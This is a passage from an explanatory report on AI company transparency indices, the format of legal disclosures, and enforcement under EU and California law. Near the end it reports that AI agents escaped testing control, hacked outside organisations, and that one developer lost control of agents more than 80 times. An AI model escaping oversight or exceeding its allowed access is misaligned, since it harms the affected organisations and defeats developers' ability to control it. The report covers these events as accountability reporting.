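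A newspaper can use the name to block the crawler, but it should also read the rest of the passage, where Meta writes that two of its other crawlers may bypass robots.txt in some circumstances. Meta still received the point because companies earn it by disclosing their practice, even if website owners dislike that practice.

A score of zero can also mislead. When the team asked how much energy training had used, Meta gave the power of each chip (700 watts) and the total time the chips ran (7.38 million chip-hours). The scorers gave no point because watts measure power, not total energy. Anyone with a calculator can multiply the two figures to get about 5,200 megawatt-hours, assuming the chips ran at full power throughout. A campaigner who saw only the zero might wrongly claim that Meta had published nothing about its energy use.

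### The 2025 results

The average score was just under 41, down from 58 in 2024. The table shows the totals, who wrote each report, and the share of points each company earned on three topics.

| Company | Total | Report written by | How it acquired training data | Computing power | Usage policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | Company | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Writer | 72 | Company | 58% | 100% | 80% |
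| AI21 Labs | 66 | Company | 92% | 22% | 80% |
| Anthropic | 46 | Stanford team | 25% | 0% | 100% |
| Google | 41 | Company | 33% | 11% | 80% |
| Amazon | 39 | Company | 17% | 11% | 80% |
| OpenAI | 35 | Company | 8% | 0% | 60% |
| DeepSeek | 32 | Stanford team | 17% | 44% | 60% |
| Meta | 31 | Company | 33% | 22% | 40% |
| Alibaba | 26 | Stanford team | 17% | 11% | 60% |
| Mistral | 18 | Stanford team | 0% | 0% | 60% |
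| Midjourney | 14 | Stanford team | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| xAI | 14 | Stanford team | 0% | 11% | 60% |

Companies disclosed least about the properties of their training data, such as its size and languages, earning 15% of the points on average. They did little better on computing power (26%), how much people use their models and for what (25%), and who depends on those models and with what effects (29%). Ten of the thirteen companies gave no figure for energy, carbon or water. Only IBM named the sources of its licensed data, although the press has reported many licensing deals.

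The three highest scorers sell mainly to businesses. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers take on some of a model's risks when they build products with it, so they ask more questions before buying. Most consumers can't directly use a description of training data. This pattern is a problem for consumer groups, because the companies whose chatbots their members use mostly rank low in the table.

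### Why the fall from 58 is not a clean trend

The team rewrote most of the test between the two editions. Only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the rest were modified, merged or split. Some indicators became stricter. Under the old rules, for example, a company could earn a point for describing its model's abilities as vaguely as "text generation".

The set of companies changed too. The 2025 edition added Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, which averaged less than 22 points. The nine companies that appeared in both editions lost only five or six points on average, and two of them, IBM and Writer, gained many points. So most of the fall in the overall average came from scoring a different set of companies.

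Even a single company's two scores may not be comparable. Mistral dropped from 55 to 18, but the team scored a model whose weights anyone could download in 2024 and a closed model in 2025. Mistral also wrote its own report in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta's fall from 60 to 31 is partly due to the new questions, but Meta also disclosed less. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), a summary by members of the team, Meta released no technical report for Llama 4.

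A watchdog that wants to show that companies have become more secretive can find better evidence in their individual answers than in the average score, and that evidence holds however the average changed. AI21 Labs disclosed the size of its training data in 2024 (1.2 trillion tokens) but withheld it in 2025. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as the provider of its computing power in 2024 but gave no answer in 2025.

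No 2026 edition of the index had appeared by early December 2026. A journal published the 2025 edition this year, so some citations read Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2026), but the scores are the same. Those scores describe the companies' main models as of May 2025, before the EU's duty to publish training data summaries and California's two laws took effect. The team expected the EU summaries to raise later scores, but nobody has yet used the index to check.

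### Experts who grade conduct as well

A company that behaves recklessly could still score 100 on Stanford's index by fully disclosing that behaviour. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, designed its *AI Safety Index* (2026) to catch such companies by also grading what they do. The index's 37 indicators include how models perform on safety tests, how companies respond when their products cause harm, how they treat whistleblowers and what military work they take on.

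The institute gathers evidence from public sources and a 35-question survey of the companies. A panel of seven experts awards letter grades in six areas. The indicators have no fixed weights, so each expert decides which matter most. The institute averages the experts' grades for each area, then averages the six results. It published the latest edition in July 2026, using evidence up to 3 June.

| Company | Overall | Score | Winter 2025 | Information sharing | Current harms | Answered the survey |
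|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B+ | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | B- | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | B- | C | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D | D+ | D- | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D | D | C- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | D | C- | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | D | F | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D | D- | D- | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | Not graded | D- | F | No |

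Companies that disclose more do not always behave better. Meta got a better grade than Z.ai for sharing information but a worse one for current harms. Stanford's team found that developers of open-weight models were more transparent on average, but *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that open models did worst in a new comparison that tested how models behave when they act on their own.

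The letter grades look more decisive than the scores behind them. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both have a C, but OpenAI is about 0.02 points short of a C+ and Google DeepMind barely earned its C. A headline saying OpenAI had been downgraded since winter would be accurate, but about 0.02 more points would have prevented the downgrade.

Outsiders also can't trace a grade back to its causes, as they can with Meta's point for its crawler. The institute publishes the evidence and some of the experts' comments but keeps their individual grades confidential. Its published method doesn't include a stage for companies to respond to draft grades. The institute also has to assume that official company reports are truthful, which it acknowledges is a significant limitation.

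### What companies object to

Stanford's team contacted 23 companies for the 2025 edition, and only seven (30%) agreed to write reports, compared with 74% the year before, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined. One company said it did not see itself as an AI developer, another said this kind of transparency did not suit a business that sells to other businesses, and a third said its staff were too busy.

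Companies also explained why they withheld particular answers. Anthropic used the same sentence for 27 of the 100 indicators, saying that the information was proprietary and that it was protecting its "competitive advantages and intellectual property". Google gave more specific reasons, arguing that details of its training data could help someone poison that data, and that the amount of computing power, combined with other facts about the model, could help rivals and attackers work out how Google built it.

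IBM earned all 34 points for disclosing what went into its model, but its methods are probably worth less to a rival than Google's. IBM put the cost of that model at about $10 million, and it is not competing to build the most capable systems. Still, Google's argument that disclosure would help rivals is much weaker for some questions than for others. A rival would gain little, for example, from the names of the companies that label Google's data.

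By contrast, participation in the institute's survey has risen. In July 2025, only three of seven companies answered it, namely OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) (Future of Life Institute, 2025). A year later five of nine did, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, though xAI had stopped. None of the four that did not answer in 2026 is known to have explained why.

Companies would have some grounds to question the neutrality of the Future of Life Institute, which is running a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation that it announced this year. Its information-sharing indicators include whether a company answered the institute's own survey, what position it takes on safety laws, and whether it endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A company can disagree with that call and still be very open about its models. One of the seven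 experts, Sneha Revanur, also runs Encode, whose general counsel publicly sided against OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex in February. A watchdog that cites the grades should expect companies to raise these points, though none of them makes the grades wrong.

### How much a score depends on cooperation

In Stanford's 2025 edition, the companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points and the others averaged 25. Some of that gap comes from the method, because a company can use its report to publish facts that nobody outside could have found, such as how its teams are organised. The right of reply also raised scores by almost 10 points on average. A ten-point gap between two companies may therefore mean only that one put more work into answering.

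As a rough check on this, the researchers looked at six indicators that require a company to have published something, such as a change log or terms of use, so a written report should make little difference. Companies with their own reports still scored higher, with 4.6 out of 6 against 3.5 for the others. The companies that refuse to take part seem to be more secretive, but by less than the total scores suggest. Anthropic came fourth without writing a report, although it responded at length to its draft scores.

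The index can't easily stop relying on companies' cooperation, because that is also how it gets them to disclose more. In 2024, when the team first asked for written reports, companies made new information public on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Scoring only what was already public would have made the comparison fairer, but the public would have learned less.

### Who has used the scores

Journalists are the most visible users. The institute says it wants to create "reputational pressure", and its grades suit news stories. *It’s ‘kind of jarring’* (Kulp, 2025) likened the winter edition to a report card that no company would be proud of. The news agency AFP reported the July 2026 ranking in Digital Journal's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026), and a public radio programme covered it in WKNO's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments,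 study finds* (2026).

In July, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) gave the grades less prominence than the finding that four companies had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development. Anthropic's change had been public since February, but the institute compared all four companies and had named experts comment on them. A reporter would have needed days to compare the old and new frameworks.

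Legislators appear to have used Stanford's questions more than its scores. Wan and colleagues write that the first edition contributed to the AI Act's transparency rules for general-purpose models and to the Foundation Model Transparency Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress. This is the team's own account, and one of its leaders, Rishi Bommasani, was also an author of the EU's code of practice. The claim is still plausible, because someone drafting a disclosure law needs a list of things to disclose. The team, in turn, matched its 2025 questions on data to the EU template.

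Stanford HAI's summary mentions the British lawmakers' criticism of Google over Gemini 2.5. PauseAI's campaign prompted that criticism more than three months before the index came out, so the index can't be credited with it.

eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reported the grades to businesses choosing a supplier, but warned that the grades do not certify how safely a model performs in use. Wan and colleagues hope that investors will use their index too, but no investor is known to have made a decision because of either index. No trade union, authors' society or consumer group is known to have used a score to get a company to change something.

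The best evidence that these indices affect companies is the new information companies published when Stanford's team asked for it. For example, an earlier study found that 11 of 16 companies had published nothing by the end of 2024 about how they protected their models from theft. In the 2025 index, 8 of 13 companies described their measures, and the team says some did so because of its questions.

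### Points for answers nobody can use

Companies can earn some of Stanford's points with answers that don't help a lay reader. One indicator covers how a company's data workers are paid, where they live and what protections they have, and a company can earn the point by stating that it doesn't know. Another covers what the company pays for licensed data, and a company can earn that point by saying that its contracts forbid it to answer. This is fair to companies, which can't disclose information they don't have or aren't allowed to share. But a union that saw a 1 for labour practices would expect the company to have disclosed what its workers are paid.

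Other answers are complete but hard to interpret. IBM received the point for reporting its risk tests as a list of scores, such as 0.85 for explicit content and 0.81 for leaking personal information, with a note that high scores are good. But a parent or a privacy group can't tell from this list whether 0.81 is good enough, or how often the model leaked personal information.

The original indicators covered whether a company described its model's risks in terms laypeople could follow. The 2025 definitions do not mention lay readers. The new version is stricter in other ways. It counts a test as reproducible only if the code and prompts are published, which helps researchers much more than anyone else. The index is a good measure of how much a company has disclosed, but it was not designed to measure how many people could use the disclosures.

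### What a total hides

The totals in Stanford's table are almost useless to an environmental group. Meta, with 31 points, published a carbon figure of 1,999 tons for training Llama 4. Anthropic, Google, Amazon and OpenAI all scored higher but published no such figure. An authors' society would also learn slightly more from Meta than from Anthropic about where the training data came from, although Anthropic leads by 15 points overall. Anthropic's lead comes largely from other subjects, such as its usage policies and its accounts of how it limits risks.

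The institute's overall grades have the same weakness, with higher stakes. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, noted that Anthropic ranked first and that the panel criticized its "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike that killed about 120 girls at a school in Iran. Anthropic's chief executive said he did not know how its system had been used. Military work is one of nine indicators under current harms, where Anthropic's B- was the best grade any company received. Since the experts chose their own weights and their grades are confidential, a peace group can't tell how much the military work lowered that grade.

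A watchdog can use Stanford's index without relying on the total score, because the index includes the company's words, the score and the reason for every indicator. A group can pick the five or six questions that matter to its members and read the answers. A specific finding, such as "Meta has not named the public datasets it used for Llama 4", is harder to remember than "Meta scored 31 out of 100", but it gives Meta a claim to answer or correct, and a publisher can see why it matters.

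## Document formats that help or hinder a lay reader

Whether a watchdog can get a specific finding out of a disclosure depends partly on how the company laid it out. These are the features that matter most, with the steps of use that each one affects:

| What helps | What hinders | Steps affected |
|---|---|---|
| One predictable location | A buried help page | Finding |
| A file anyone can save and search | A portal that only displays pages | Finding the right passage, comparing |
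| Dated versions that stay online | Silent edits | Comparing, making a claim |
| One named model | A whole family of models | Comparing, making a claim |
| Fixed questions | Free prose | Understanding, comparing |
| "None" or "not applicable" | Silence | Making a claim |
| Numbers and names | "May" and "some" | Making a claim, getting a response |
| Redactions with reasons | Unexplained gaps | Understanding, getting a response |

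The AI laws are too new to show how much each feature matters, but researchers have measured how companies complied with older disclosure rules on privacy statistics in California, hiring software in New York City and nutrition labelling in the US. This research was not a controlled test of formats, because the rules also differ in who enforces them and what companies stand to lose.

### Finding a document and keeping a copy

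New York City's Local Law 144 covers employers that use automated tools to screen job applicants. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *AEDT FAQ*. An independent auditor must test the tool for racial and sex bias every year. The employer must post a clear and conspicuous summary on its website, but the city keeps no public collection of these summaries.

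*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) reports that six researchers spent hundreds of hours locating and processing 116 audits, which employers and vendors had published in 44 reports. The researchers searched careers pages, job descriptions, privacy policies and auditors' own sites. The lead author works for the American Civil Liberties Union, which has technical staff, but most of the searching required no technical skill.

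Employers also tended to post each new audit at the same web address as the last, which erased the old one. One report disappeared before the researchers had saved it properly, so they had to drop it from their data. The researchers recommend that employers send every audit to the city for a central page, and also post it at a standard address that ends with the year. This would make audits easy to find and prevent silent edits, with very little work for the employer.

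California already has a central list for one industry. Data brokers, which trade in information about people they have no direct dealings with, must register with the state and publish how many privacy requests they receive. *Privacy Without Remedy* (Gueorguieva, King and colleagues, 2026) could therefore start from a list of 522 brokers, and it found that only 9% had published everything the law required. The list also let the researchers calculate the share that had failed to report, a calculation nobody can make in New York.

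AI companies have put their EU training data summaries on model pages, compliance pages and help pages. The summaries' titles also vary, so a search for the official title could miss some, such as Microsoft's for Phi-4. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Recommendations*, ask companies to use the official title, keep old versions available and gather their legal documents in one place.

A document's format affects how easily a lay reader can search it or copy from it. New York's audits came as reports, slides and web pages, and the researchers had to copy some tables by hand. Blankvoort and colleagues found Hugging Face's summary for SmolLM3, a web page, particularly difficult to export. Anthropic first displayed its SB 53 framework in a viewer that had no download button and seemed to show only pictures of the pages. One reader got around this by asking Claude, Anthropic's own model,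 to find the underlying PDF in the page's network traffic. AI tools may make such obstacles less serious, but a small watchdog shouldn't need a workaround to search a public document.

### Knowing which product a document covers

Local Law 144 lets auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so a job applicant who reads a bias audit on an employer's website may wrongly assume that it describes that employer's hiring. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that had posted the audit. They found reports from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington that seemed to include results from the same analyses of HireVue tools.

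Pooling data from several employers can be reasonable when one employer has too few applicants for a meaningful test, but a reader can't tell when it has happened. Many audits also gave no version number for the tool, so when a selection rate changed between 2023 and 2024, the researchers did not know whether the tool had changed too. An artists' group has a similar problem with Google's summaries of whole model families. A document that covers several products can still be usable if the company lists every version and states which answers differ between them.

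### Fixed questions and free prose

California's privacy law requires large companies to publish yearly counts of the requests they receive to see personal data, delete it or stop its sale. The law specifies the figures but not the layout. Companies can put them in the privacy policy or on another page linked from it, as Inside Privacy's *CCPA Consumer Request Metrics Reporting Due July 1, 2021* (2021) explains. They can also report either the mean or the median response time. If a company answers nine requests in one day and the tenth in 91 days, its mean is ten days and its median is one.

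IAPP's *Data privacy requests metrics*, an analysis of 52 companies by a privacy professionals' association, lists further differences, such as what counts as a denial. Wells Fargo included people outside California in its count of requests to stop the sale or sharing of data, so a company that counted only Californians would report fewer requests even if it received just as many. Shen and colleagues cite a 2021 Politico article that called California's unstandardised privacy disclosures "functionally useless."

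Although these figures are inconsistent, they can still support a conclusion if the effect is large enough. Corren (2024), in *Gaining or Losing Control?*, used two years of them from about 130 firms to show that very few consumers exercise their privacy rights. Earlier research had relied on surveys and experiments. The figures are a poor basis for ranking two companies.

A plain table also lets a reader catch oddities that a general statement about privacy would not reveal. Paramount's *CCPA Metrics 2025* reports that the company received 70 requests for access to personal data, complied with 69 and denied 15, which makes 84 outcomes for 70 requests. The deletion figures in the next row add up exactly. Perhaps Paramount counted partly granted requests twice, but a reader needs only arithmetic to notice the mismatch and ask the company about it.

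Answers can still vary when a template asks for descriptions. Blankvoort and colleagues found that the narrative fields in the EU's training data form produced such different answers that comparing them took much more work. They want more structured questions and a guide to what each field should contain. Under its Digital Services Act, the EU has also introduced standard templates for online platforms' content moderation reports. Those reports are too recent to show whether lay readers will use them.

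### When silence has several meanings

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators acted as job seekers and checked 391 employers for compliance with New York's hiring law. They found 18 bias audits and 13 notices telling applicants about an automated tool. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, since some may not have used such a tool and others may have posted the audit where the investigators could not find it. An employer can also decide that the law does not cover its tool because a human's opinion counts for more than the software's score.

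The researchers call this null compliance, meaning that an outsider can't tell whether a missing document is a breach. Requiring every large employer to post either an audit or a statement such as "We use no tool covered by Local Law 144" would remove much of the uncertainty, because a former recruiter who had used such a tool could contradict the statement. AI developers could likewise list the models for which they believe they owe no EU summary, with the reason. Watchdogs would then not have to guess why OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol.

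An omission from a published document is easier to criticise than a failure to publish. An employer that posts an audit under Local Law 144 has in effect accepted that the law applies. The law requires the employer to state when it first used the tool, but Gerchick and colleagues could not find that date in 86% of the audits. A lay group could check for the date in minutes and name the employers that left it out.

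When brokers left a field blank in California's broker registry, the state's system entered a zero, so researchers could not tell which brokers had received no requests and which had not reported. They also could not check the registry against the brokers' websites, because the 2025 registry listed figures for 2023 while the websites listed figures for 2024.

Journalists now rely on data brokers' own counts of privacy requests. Bloomberg Government's *Most California Data Brokers Saw Few Privacy Opt-Out Requests* (2026) reported that close to 150 of about 570 brokers said they had received no deletion requests. Even if these reports are accurate, some brokers may have received no requests because people could not send them. Gueorguieva and colleagues tested the request processes of 250 brokers and found that 43% did not let consumers exercise all their rights.

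### Gaps a reader can measure

A document that withholds or lacks information can still help a lay reader if it shows how much is missing. New York's bias audits must give the number of applicants whose race or sex is unknown. The main statistic in these audits is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate for the most selected group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8, which just meets a rule of thumb US regulators use to look for discrimination.

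Now suppose the tool also scored 50 people whose sex is unknown. If they were all women and the tool rejected them all, it advanced 40 of 150 women, and the ratio falls to about 0.53. If it advanced them all, the ratio rises to 1.2. The true ratio is probably somewhere between, but a reader who knows about these 50 people can see that 0.8 is much less certain than it looks.

Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the audits that gave enough information and found that the ratio could have been below 0.8 in 70% of cases. They acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to have all come from one group. When they assumed that the missing applicants resembled the known ones, the share fell to 28%.

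Readers can rarely use arithmetic to learn about what an AI document redacts, but the explanations that SB 53 requires could help them instead. A reader who saw "We removed two test results because they describe a method of attack; both were below our threshold" would know what kind of evidence is missing and which conclusion depends on it. A watchdog could then ask an outside reviewer to confirm that both results were below the threshold. If the company only blacked out the text, or removed it without notice, the watchdog would have no such claim to check.

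### Numbers that nobody checks

The US nutrition label has almost every helpful feature in the table. It is printed on the package, covers one product, and gives numerical answers to a fixed set of questions. Supporters of AI transparency often cite it as a model, but Shen and colleagues point out how little the authorities have done to check its accuracy. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tested random samples and found that 48% of products had labels with incorrect vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture, which share responsibility for food labels, later stopped random testing. Between 1998 and 2008 the FDA obtained only two court injunctions against misleading labels.

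A shopper comparing the vitamin content of two juices in 1994 could have followed every step correctly and still bought the wrong one. A laboratory can at least test juice, but an outsider who has only a finished AI model usually can't determine how much data it was trained on.

Penalties can also push companies towards useless answers. After US law made sesame a labelled allergen, more foods listed it as an ingredient, because companies risked less by declaring sesame unnecessarily than by failing to declare it. Shoppers with the allergy then had fewer products to choose from. AI companies make a similar choice when they write that their data "may" include copyrighted works.

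New York's experience suggests that readers can find more in published documents than officials do. The city reviewed 32 companies' audits and identified one problem. The State Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same set, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The auditors also made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools, and 75% never reached the responsible department, which a better document format would not have changed.

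### Information that fits a decision

In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil studied why some transparency policies work and many do not. They found that people generally use information when it fits a decision they are already making. A hygiene grade in a restaurant's window works well because diners see it while choosing where to eat. If enough diners avoid a restaurant with a bad grade, its owner has a reason to improve hygiene.

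The finding explains why few people would read a company's privacy statistics before buying from it. But California's attorney general justified the reporting rule partly as a way to let academics, consumer advocates and business groups analyse the data, and academics and journalists have done so.

Even a well-timed disclosure may not help a reader who has no real choice. New York's notices are meant to reach people when they apply for a job, which is when they could decide to avoid an automated tool. But someone who needs work may have nowhere better to apply, and employers don't have to offer a human review unless another law requires it. Chatbot users may also lack a real choice if every capable model was trained on much the same web pages.

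More information can also make a decision harder. Shen and colleagues cite US home loans, where borrowers may face 50 disclosure forms. They recommend designing AI disclosures for intermediaries such as journalists, academics and non-profits, who can turn them into something the public can use.

Watchdogs usually have small decisions to make, such as which crawlers a publisher should block or which employer a union should write to. A format suited to these decisions would put the names of the crawler and the labelling company near the top, before any general account of how the model learned. Blankvoort and colleagues suggest workshops to test the EU form's fields with their intended users. These would be a cheap way to find out which answers lead to a decision and which ones readers skip.

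### Rewriting a vague sentence

In its Californian training data statement, OpenAI wrote that it uses "a variety of data sources, including publicly available data". The sentence is probably true, but a website owner can't do anything with it. Here is an invented replacement. The details do not describe OpenAI's practices:

> We trained ExampleModel 2 partly on public web pages. Our crawler, ExampleBot, collected pages from March 2024 to January 2026. It skipped any page that the site's robots.txt file blocked it from on the day of the visit, and it collected nothing from behind a login. We also used the January 2026 release of Common Crawl. We published this statement on 1 March 2026 and link to earlier versions below.

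A website owner could compare each detail with records outside the company:

| Detail | What to compare it with | What would be worth asking about |
|---|---|---|
| Crawler's name and dates | The site's server records | Visits during the collection period |
| Respect for robots.txt | Dated copies of the site's own file | ExampleBot took pages after the site had blocked it |
| Nothing from behind a login | Records of requests for subscribers' pages | ExampleBot obtained a page that needs a password |
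| Common Crawl release | Common Crawl's public index | The site appears in that release |
| Publication date | A saved copy of the statement | The wording changed but the date did not |

The owner might need a web hosting company's help to get the server records. Other programs can use ExampleBot's name, so the owner should send the AI company the time and network address of a suspicious visit before accusing it. A visit from the real crawler shows that it collected the page, but the company may have discarded the page before training.

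The replacement leaves out the amount of text from each source, the mixture, the filters and the list of sites, which are the details companies most often describe as secret. The EU form already covers most of what the replacement contains, so a company that has completed the form properly has little reason to withhold the same facts in California.

A more precise statement would still carry more risk than OpenAI's sentence. A single server record could prove part of it wrong, and the company would have to update it for each model. A lawyer might reasonably prefer wording that stays true whatever the engineers do, especially when the law requires only a high-level summary. Regulators could weaken that objection by asking every developer the same questions, so that a company that answered precisely would not be the only one taking that risk.

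Some vague sentences remain uncheckable even with added detail. OpenAI wrote that it takes steps to "reduce the amount of personal information in our training datasets". Replacing this with "We removed 97% of phone numbers" would be more specific, but nobody outside the company could test the figure. A more useful replacement would name an independent auditor who had tested a sample of the data, and link to the auditor's report.

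### What strict formats cost

Companies tend to disclose only what a form requires. New York's law requires statistics on race and sex, and nearly every audit that Gerchick and colleagues reviewed covered only those. Age and disability are also long-standing grounds for discrimination in hiring, but the law does not require statistics on them, so a watchdog for older workers learns little even from a perfect audit. The EU template has the same gap for unions that want information about data labelling.

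A document can also meet the format's requirements and contain almost no information. Local Law 144 allows auditors to use test data when an employer has too little real data. Some auditors gave imaginary applicants scores from a random number generator. Random scores will usually be similar for men and women, so the table looks reassuring but contains no evidence about how the tool treats real people. A lay reader can discover this only if the audit states where the scores came from, so a template needs a field for the source of each number.

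Fixed fields can remove context that a reader needs. The 52 companies in IAPP's analysis reported 4.7 million access requests in total, but one company accounted for nearly 3 million, so an average would describe none of them well. A comment box beside each fixed answer partly solves this. The Polish developer SpeakLeash used one on the EU form to explain that its data included Wikipedia pages in Silesian and Kashubian, which matters to speakers of those languages and would not fit in a tick box. The comment should add to the fixed answer rather than replace it, because a company that can write prose instead of a number will often do so.

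The burden on small developers is a fair concern, and Shen and colleagues warn against rules that overload small companies without changing large ones. Encouragingly, small teams in the EU have so far filled in the training data form better than the largest companies. The team behind Apertus told the Dublin researchers that their grading questions could help small and open developers complete it. Most of the work is recording where the data came from while building the model. Without those records, a developer will find any format hard to complete, but with good ones, it may find a form easier than writing a statement from scratch and paying a lawyer to review it.

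Shen and colleagues cite Daniel Ho's research on restaurant grading as evidence that enforcing disclosure can draw resources, including officials' time, away from more serious violations. The online form that Blankvoort and colleagues propose for the AI Office could save some of that time by rejecting incomplete summaries automatically. But a company that can't leave a box empty may enter a zero or a meaningless phrase instead. The form should therefore offer "none", "not applicable", "unknown" and "withheld" as separate answers, and require a reason for the last two.

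## What happens after a watchdog finds a fault

A well-designed document makes it easier for a watchdog to find a fault, but only officials and courts can order a company to correct it. Their powers differ a great deal between the European Union and California.

### Who can act, and what it could cost the company

The AI Office has the stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, get access to a model for testing, require the company to make changes and impose fines, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's briefing. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, a company that intentionally or negligently gives the Office incorrect, incomplete or misleading information risks a fine up to the same maximum.

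Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the European Commission sends the company its preliminary findings and must allow at least 21 days for a written reply. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. A gap in a training data summary is unlikely to meet that test.

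In California, only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, up to $1 million per violation, so a watchdog can't sue a company for breaking its own safety framework. AB 2013 sets no penalty and names no enforcer, but the attorney general could probably enforce it through the state's unfair competition law, which covers business practices that break other laws. Private plaintiffs can use that law too, but only if the practice cost them money or property, and an author would struggle to show that a vague statement caused such a loss.

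SB 53's largest fine, $1 million per violation, is very little to these companies. A company at the law's revenue minimum of $500 million a year takes in that much in less than 18 hours. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes it in in 26 minutes, and its maximum EU fine would be $600 million. According to the San Francisco Public Press, legislators cut SB 53's largest fine from $10 million shortly before they passed the bill. Nobody has established how to count violations, so a company that breaks the same promise with five models might owe up to $1 million or up to $5 million. An official finding may hurt a company more than the fine, since customers and other plaintiffs can cite it.

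### What a watchdog can file

Any person or organisation can use the European Commission's *AI Act Complaint Tool* to complain about AI systems, meaning finished products such as chatbots. The tool doesn't cover the documents that watchdogs have mostly been reading, because it excludes Articles 53 to 55 of the Act, which contain the duties on training data summaries, copyright, model testing and incident reports. A consumer group or newspaper could use it to report a chatbot that doesn't tell people they are talking to a machine, but not to report that the training data summary for the underlying model has no list of domains.

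The Commission takes complaints about the excluded articles through a second channel, but only from "downstream providers", businesses that build AI products on a general-purpose model (European Commission, *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models*, 2026). Some of a watchdog's allies may qualify. A newspaper that has built a chatbot for its readers on another company's model is probably a downstream provider, so it could complain about the missing domain list. Complainants have to give their names, and PPC Land, an advertising-industry news site, points out that the accused company can get access to the file. Few businesses will therefore want to accuse a supplier they depend on.

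| Route | Who can use it | Does it cover disclosures about models? | What the sender can expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU complaint tool | Anyone, by name | No | A reference number, and notice if the complaint is outside the Office's remit |
| EU downstream channel | Businesses that build on a model, by name | Yes | Notice if the complaint is ineligible, and a chance to comment before the Commission closes proceedings that the complaint started |
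| EU whistleblower tool | People professionally connected to a provider, anonymously if they wish | Yes | Progress updates through a secure inbox |
| Cal OES portal | Anyone | No, only critical safety incidents | No guaranteed review |
| Letter to the AI Office or California's attorney general | Anyone | Yes | No ruling |

A watchdog can send its findings to officials, as the Dublin researchers did with the AI Office, but it has no right to a decision on whether a company's disclosure was adequate. If the Office ignores a letter, an organisation based in the EU can complain to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU bodies but has no power over AI companies.

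National authorities handle complaints about many other AI products, and some countries were slow to set up these authorities. Gao reported that only eight member states had told the Commission about their contact points by March 2026. Denmark still had no national supervisor in August, according to B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026).

### What officials have done so far

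The Commission's August information requests to more than 30 companies were its first regulatory move under the Act, according to Borak (2026) in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. In July, McNeil (2026) reported in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* that the AI Office was due to gain 38 new staff.

By October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported doubts about whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a test. One difficulty is that its duties apply to companies that have put a model on the EU market, and at least one of the models in the Hugging Face incident was unreleased.

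The Commission can use its investigative powers before it opens formal proceedings, so news of an investigation does not necessarily mean that proceedings have begun. As of early December, no formal proceedings or fines against the maker of a general-purpose model were publicly known.

California has gone further by suing OpenAI, though it isn't clear that the suit relies on SB 53. The attorney general filed the case in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November, according to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026). The first page of the attorney general's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. SB 53 could still play a part, since a breach of it might count as unfair competition.

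Some of the state's allegations are like those a watchdog might make. OpenAI had assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. The state alleges that in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. No court has ruled on these allegations.

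No company is known to have paid a penalty under SB 53, and the Midas Project's allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex remains unresolved.

### What reading documents cannot prove

A reader can find contradictions by comparing documents, but can't tell whether consistent documents are true. Suppose a company promises in its framework to have a safety team review each model before staff use it, then writes in the system card that the team did so. Although the two passages match, the review may have lasted a month or ten minutes, or may never have happened. An outsider would need internal records or a witness to find out.

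In September OpenAI disclosed six incidents in addition to the one at Hugging Face. According to California's complaint, OpenAI later admitted to the Attorney General's Office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Many of those cases may have been minor. But even a careful reader of OpenAI's posts would have had no reason to suspect a number that high, because readers can't tell from a list of incidents whether others were left out.

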